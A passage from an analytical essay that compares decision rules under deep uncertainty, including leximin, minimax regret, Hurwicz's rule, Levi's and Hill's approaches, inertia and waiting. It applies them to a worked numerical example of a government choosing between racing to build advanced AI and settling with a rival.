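Now suppose an analyst divides the second state in two, because racing could go wrong through a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of control. Racing yields 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and settling yields 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, so the government settles. If another analyst then divides the third state into a secret breach and an open one, each option has three zeros and the government races again. The choice has changed twice, though nobody has learned anything about AI or the rival. Leximin depends on how many states end in catastrophe under each option, and people can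 change that number by describing a danger in more detail.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, shows that under fairly general assumptions, leximin is the only rule that meets a certain list of conditions. One is dominance, which requires an option to rank higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Another is that states in which all the options do equally well make no difference. A third rules out always choosing as if the best will happen. However, dividing a state can change leximin's choice, and Maskin thinks that ruling out such changes captures complete ignorance better than any other property.

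Leximin can sometimes break a tie because it ignores states in which the options do equally well. Suppose a third country might build an uncontrolled AI system whatever the two rivals do. Extinction is then possible whether the government races or settles, so maximin produces a tie. Leximin ignores that state, so the government settles if people would survive a betrayal by the rival. Dividing the states more finely can't reverse this result as long as racing leads to extinction in every state where settling does. That condition may fail if the rival could cheat and then lose control of its AI, because the government that settled might have won safely by racing.

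Other rules have trouble with the division of states too. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that a rule can avoid the problem only by giving up something else that seems reasonable. The proof compares three options after someone has divided State 2 into two parts:

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 2 | 1 | 1 |
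| Second option | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third option | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the division, the first option yields 2 and 1, and the second yields 1 and 2. Someone with no reason to think either state more likely should find them equally good. If dividing a state makes no difference, they are still equally good afterwards. The second and third options are equally good as well, because swapping State 1 and State 2b turns one into the other. It follows that the first and third are equally good. But the third is better in State 2a and the same everywhere else, so by dominance it should rank higher. (The proof also assumes that adding or removing an option doesn't change how the others compare.)

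Maximin avoids the contradiction by violating dominance. It ranks the first and third options as equal because both have a worst outcome of 1, and it often ranks racing and settling as equal for the same reason. The contradiction would be harmless if there were one correct way to divide the states. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option would turn out differently in them, but expects this would produce an enormous number of states.

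Leximin also assumes extreme caution, since it lets a slight improvement in a bad outcome outweigh any loss in the better ones. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) reports a result by Mackenzie that, in a suitable framework, leximin reflects maximal risk aversion. The rule does not combine well with maxmin expected utility, because a convex set of priors usually contains priors arbitrarily close to the worst one, which leaves no next-worst prior to consider.

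### Grading the catastrophes

Maximin produces a tie because both catastrophes are valued at 0, and a government could break it by deciding which is worse. Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges how serious a threat is partly by its potential for harm and partly by whether people see the damage as reversible. A misalignment catastrophe is permanent by definition, but a country might recover from a rival's betrayal.

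Plain maximin gives no weight to a chance of recovery, because the worst betrayal is one from which nobody recovers. A government using it has to decide whether even that is better than losing control of AI. Under maxmin expected utility, a chance of recovery raises the expected value of betrayal. If the betrayed party has a 25% chance of recovering to a position worth 0.4, and otherwise ends up with 0, betrayal is worth 0.1.

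With betrayal worth $b$ and an upper probability of catastrophe of 40% under racing, the government settles if

$$\bar{p}_S < \frac{0.30}{0.9-b}$$

The limit is 33% when $b$ is 0 and 37.5% when $b$ is 0.1. When $b$ is −0.1, so that betrayal is slightly worse than a misalignment catastrophe, the limit drops to exactly 30% and the two options in the example tie.

On this scale, a government that values betrayal at 0.1 would be indifferent between certain betrayal and a gamble with a 10% chance of safe victory and a 90% chance of a misalignment catastrophe. A government that values it at 0 would take the gamble for any chance of victory, however small. Many people would probably refuse the gamble even with a 50% chance of victory, which means they value betrayal above 0.5 and should settle as long as the upper probability of betrayal is no more than 75%. Grading the catastrophes can therefore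 matter much more than small changes in the priors.

Two things weaken this argument. First, if a betrayer had a 15% chance of losing control, a betrayal otherwise worth 0.5 would be worth 0.425, and the limit would fall from 75% to about 63%. Second, a government that thinks subjugation is tolerable must also think that losing the race safely is tolerable, which makes racing somewhat less dangerous than the example implies. Whether subjugation is tolerable is a moral and political judgement as well as a strategic one, and people in the same country may disagree about it.

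### Plausibility thresholds

Gardiner would apply maximin only to realistic threats, and this restriction could break a tie by removing one catastrophe from the comparison. Sunstein finds this puzzling because maximin is meant for people who know nothing about the probabilities, yet anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. Resnik's test avoids this problem by requiring scientific arguments instead of a probability.

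The proposed guidance to American agencies in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* is similar. Agencies would consider even unlikely catastrophic outcomes, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture". They would also have to disclose that they could not quantify the probability with reasonable confidence. Both a misalignment catastrophe and betrayal could probably pass this test, in which case it would exclude some far-fetched scenarios but not break the tie.

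A numerical threshold doesn't help much either. In the two-prior example, only a threshold between 30% and 40% would favour settling, as with the consistency requirement. A lower threshold leaves the tie in place, while a higher one excludes both catastrophes, so the government races because the worst remaining outcome is 1 for racing and 0.9 for settling. But hardly anyone would call a 25% chance of catastrophe too implausible to consider.

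Another drawback is that any cut-off is sharp. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) replaces the cut-off with a degree to which each state counts as a possibility. One rule it examines is a version of maximin that uses these degrees as weights. If all outcomes have positive values, a single state that doesn't count as a possibility at all, and so has a weight of zero, makes every option tie, because each option's worst weighted value is then 0.

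The same rule can favor the opposite choice if the zero point of the scale changes. Suppose a misalignment catastrophe is worth −10, betrayal −4 and everything else −1. The state in which racing goes wrong has a weight of 0.3, and the state in which the rival cheats has a weight of 0.9. The worst weighted value is −3 for racing and −3.6 for settling, so the government races. Adding 11 to every outcome doesn't change the differences between them, but the worst weighted value becomes 0.3 for racing and 3 for settling, so the government settles. Anyone who uses these weights has to justify the zero point as well as the weights.

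### Rules that look beyond the worst case

Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Racing falls short of settling by 0.21 under Prior A, and settling falls short of racing by 0.27 under Prior B, so the government races. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two agree only in special cases. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chemical might save a dying lake but would harm animals that drink from it. Maximin advises against adding the chemical, because the lake might die anyway, while minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson considers maximin the more precautionary rule, whereas Chisholm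 and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The government also has to decide which options to compare. If someone proposes a stricter settlement worth 0.88 under Prior A and 0.50 under Prior B, racing's largest regret rises to 0.28 while the original settlement's stays at 0.27. The government then rejects the stricter settlement but switches from racing to the original one.

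Hurwicz's rule, also called α-maxmin when applied to a set of priors, takes a weighted average of the worst and best values. Racing has an expected utility between 0.60 and 0.90 and settling between 0.63 and 0.81, so the government settles only if the worst case gets more than 0.75 of the weight. If it applies the rule to outcomes instead of expected utilities, both options have a worst value of 0 and racing has the higher best value, so it races unless the worst case gets all the weight. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* cites a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz as a strong argument for the rule. Under their axioms, which include the condition that dividing a state makes no difference, a choice can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option. Gustafsson objects that the rule violates dominance, since it ignores improvements to outcomes between the best and worst.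 Neither the theorem nor evidence about AI can determine how pessimistic a government should be.

Giving the two priors equal weight makes the government race, by 0.75 to 0.72. Sunstein objects that equal weighting is arbitrary. It also depends on how many priors people distinguish. If an analyst splits Prior A into two versions with the same probabilities, one for each way of losing control, Prior A in effect gets two thirds of the weight and the government settles, by 0.75 to 0.70. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* gives the absurd example of an investor who changes an investment decision after learning that there is no life on Mars, only because the news removes a pointless division of one of the states. A defender of equal weights can fairly cite Gustafsson's proof that rival rules have comparable faults, but the proof gives no reason to think that Priors A and B are the right two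 units to count.

Sunstein describes experiments on the distribution of income in which most people chose to maximise the average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could likewise require each option to have some minimum expected utility under every prior, then choose the qualifying option with the best average. With a minimum of 0.60 or less, both options qualify and the government races. With a minimum above 0.60 and up to 0.63, only settling qualifies. Above 0.63, neither does. People may find it easier to agree on a minimum than on a degree of pessimism, but only a very narrow range of minimums favours settling.

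Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends the test that an option must be best under at least one admissible prior, which both racing and settling passed earlier. Levi's wider theory then allows a second test, security, which favours the option with the better guaranteed minimum. If this means the lowest expected utility, the government settles, by 0.63 to 0.60, but if it means the worst outcome, the two options tie. The first test can also exclude a compromise worth 0.70 under both priors. A government maximising its minimum expected utility would choose that compromise, but Levi would reject it because under every average of A and B either racing or settling is worth at least 0.73. Whether a government should follow Levi depends on whether it regards the priors as rival opinions, one of which it ought to act on, or as dangers to insure against.

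The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed ranking sets of priors by confidence. The smallest set contains the priors that the decision maker thinks most likely to be right, and larger sets around it add more doubtful ones. Higher-stakes decisions require more confidence and so use a larger set. This avoids treating every admitted prior as equally credible, but enlarging the set doesn't always push the government in the same direction. If the set contains only the average of A and B, the government races. If a larger set adds A and B themselves, it settles. If a still larger set adds Prior C, with its 40% chance of betrayal, it races again. The government must judge how much confidence the decision needs, and because the stakes are so high, it may have to use the largest set, which includes the most doubtful priors.

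Strict Bayesians think that a single best estimate should decide. Levi explains that, on this view, people should act consistently on one definite set of probabilities even if they can't say exactly what their probabilities are. A government that takes the average of Priors A and B as its best estimate therefore races. This avoids giving extreme priors more influence than they deserve. But the government would settle if it estimated the chance of betrayal at below about 17% instead of 20%, or the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at above 28% instead of 25%. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who pointed out that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on it. The Bayesian can answer that a government has to act on something, and that a worst-case rule also relies on numbers somebody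 made up. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable to within three percentage points.

### Keeping the status quo

The unanimity rule does not rank racing against settling. For such cases, Bewley added a principle of inertia, which keeps the status quo unless some alternative is better under every admissible prior. This gives a definite answer once people agree on what the status quo is.

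If the status quo is the policy of late 2026, when the United States and China had no settlement, inertia favours racing. But the status quo could also mean a world without superintelligence, which a settlement would preserve and a race would end. A government that describes the status quo the second way will settle, even if it has the same priors and values as one that races.

Inertia can make an existing policy very hard to change. Under Prior B, racing is worth 0.90, and even a settlement with no risk of betrayal would only equal that. In the example, then, a government that starts out racing would keep racing, however much verification was available.

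The same stubbornness would protect an existing settlement. Settling is worth 0.81 under Prior A, so the chance of catastrophe from racing under that prior would have to fall from 40% to below 19% before the government abandoned the deal. If both sides behaved this way, an alarming report about one of them would be less likely to end the agreement. But both would need a reason other than the rule to sign it in the first place.

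People may have good reasons to value stability, since changing policy is disruptive and existing arrangements often reflect experience that nobody has written down. Those reasons are weaker when the existing policy is to build something unprecedented as fast as possible, because continuing to race changes the world even though the policy stays the same.

### Waiting for better information

Sunstein points out that time can turn uncertainty into ordinary risk, which may be a reason to delay a decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value, and it could be large in the two-prior example. If the government could find out which prior was right before choosing, it would settle under Prior A and get 0.81, or race under Prior B and get 0.90. Its worst-case value would then be 0.81, compared with 0.63 if it had to choose now.

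While it waits, however, a government still has to choose whether to develop AI quickly, slowly or not at all. Racing is reversible only until somebody builds a system that nobody can control. Before then, a government can race one year and negotiate the next. Parties can also leave a settlement, but one that has been falling behind a rival's secret project may leave too late.

One possible compromise is a trial settlement. Suppose the trial reveals which prior is right but could end in a betrayal worth 0. If the chance of betrayal is $q$ under both priors, the lowest value of the trial is $0.81(1-q)$, which exceeds 0.63 as long as $q$ is below about 22%. A trial race that was equally informative and equally dangerous would be worth the same, so the case for waiting favours whichever trial is safer and leaves more options open afterwards, not necessarily the more restrained one. A short settlement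 in which both sides kept their chips and staff might well be safer than another year of racing close to superintelligence, but a long one might not be.

The calculation assumes, optimistically, that the government will learn the answer. A peaceful year might mean that the rival is honest or that it is waiting for a better moment, and a year without accidents might be little evidence that more powerful AI would be safe. Sunstein quotes official American guidance, in effect until 2023, that suggested considering delay when data were lacking but warned that delay also had costs. He adds that the same lack of data would often leave agencies unable to compare the costs and benefits of delay. A government would at least need to name the evidence it was waiting for and the date by which it expected to have it.

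### The verdicts side by side

| Proposal | Choice in the two-prior example | What the government has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Race with four states, settle with five | There is a correct way to divide the states |
| Grading by severity | Settle if betrayal is the less bad catastrophe | Extinction and subjugation are comparable |
| Plausibility threshold | Tie at any threshold up to 30% | A clear line separates serious threats from others |
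| Minimax regret | Race, 0.21 against 0.27 | Missed gains count, and the list of options is complete |
| Hurwicz | Settle only if the worst case gets more than 0.75 of the weight | A particular degree of pessimism is right |
| Equal weights | Race, 0.75 to 0.72 | The two priors are equally credible |
| Average with a minimum | Settle only if the minimum is above 0.60 and at most 0.63 | One level of expected utility is the least acceptable |
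| Levi | Both admissible, then settle on security | Security means the lowest expected utility |
| Hill | Race, settle or race, as the set grows | The stakes call for a particular level of confidence |
| Single best estimate | Race, 0.75 to 0.72 | The estimate is good enough to support a small margin |
| Bewley's inertia | Keep the current policy | People agree on what the status quo is |
| Waiting | Try a settlement if the trial is safe enough | Useful evidence will arrive in time |

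The three results in favor of racing amount to one argument, so counting how many rules favor each option would not settle the choice. Equal weights and the single best estimate use the same averaged prior here, and Hurwicz's rule gives the same two scores when it weights the best and worst cases equally.

### Changing the options

So far the dangers of racing and settling have been held constant, but a government can work to reduce them. Suppose inspections bring the chance of betrayal down to 10% under both priors. Inspections are expensive and may expose secrets, so the value of a kept settlement falls from 0.9 to 0.85. Or suppose a racing government spends more on safety. This cuts the chance of catastrophe under Prior A from 40% to 20% and leaves it at 10% under Prior B, but lowers the value of a safe win to 0.95.

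| | Prior A | Prior B | Lowest value | Average | Largest regret with all four available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Settlement | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Verified settlement | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.135 |
| Safer racing | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.76 | 0.8075 | 0.05 |

Verified settlement beats plain racing under maxmin expected utility, minimax regret and equal weights. These three rules previously gave conflicting recommendations, and they now give the same one even though no one has settled which rule is right. Hurwicz's rule also favours verified settlement if the worst case gets more than 0.45 of the weight, whereas the threshold was previously 0.75. Under the inertia rule, a government that is already racing still keeps racing, because plain racing is better under Prior B.

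Some rules favor settlement at a higher chance of betrayal than others. A maxmin chooser would prefer verified settlement to plain racing as long as the upper probability of betrayal stayed below about 29%. Someone who uses equal weights, or minimax regret with only those two options, would prefer settlement only if the chance of betrayal stayed below about 12% under both priors. Inspections of the kind that Aarne and Petrie describe might keep the chance that low, but nobody has tested them between rivals in an AI race.

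The rules disagree again when safer racing is compared with verified settlement. Maxmin selects verified settlement by 0.765 to 0.76, and so does Levi's rule with security as the second test. Minimax regret and equal weights favour safer racing by a wide margin. Under Hurwicz's rule, the government would choose verified settlement only if the worst case got about 95% of the weight or more.

Each improvement in this example lowers the value of success by 0.05 and the highest chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If the same spending on safety cut the chance of catastrophe from racing under Prior A to 19% instead of 20%, the maxmin chooser would race too. In practice, the choice then depends on which danger the same spending would reduce more.

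Both improvements could easily be less effective than the table suggests. Safety work may slow a developer down and make it lose more often. If five percentage points of Prior A moved from a safe win to a safe defeat worth 0.2, the lowest value of safer racing would drop to 0.7225. Inspections may also work less well against a determined cheat. If betrayal had a 15% chance under Prior B, the lowest value of verified settlement would also drop to 0.7225. With both changes, a maxmin chooser would again face a tie.

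A government can make one of the two improvements, more safety research, without its rival's consent, but inspections require that consent. It can still develop the inspection technology alone, and it can do both kinds of work before committing to race or settle. This would cost more than choosing one path immediately, but it would replace some of the invented numbers in the table with measured costs.
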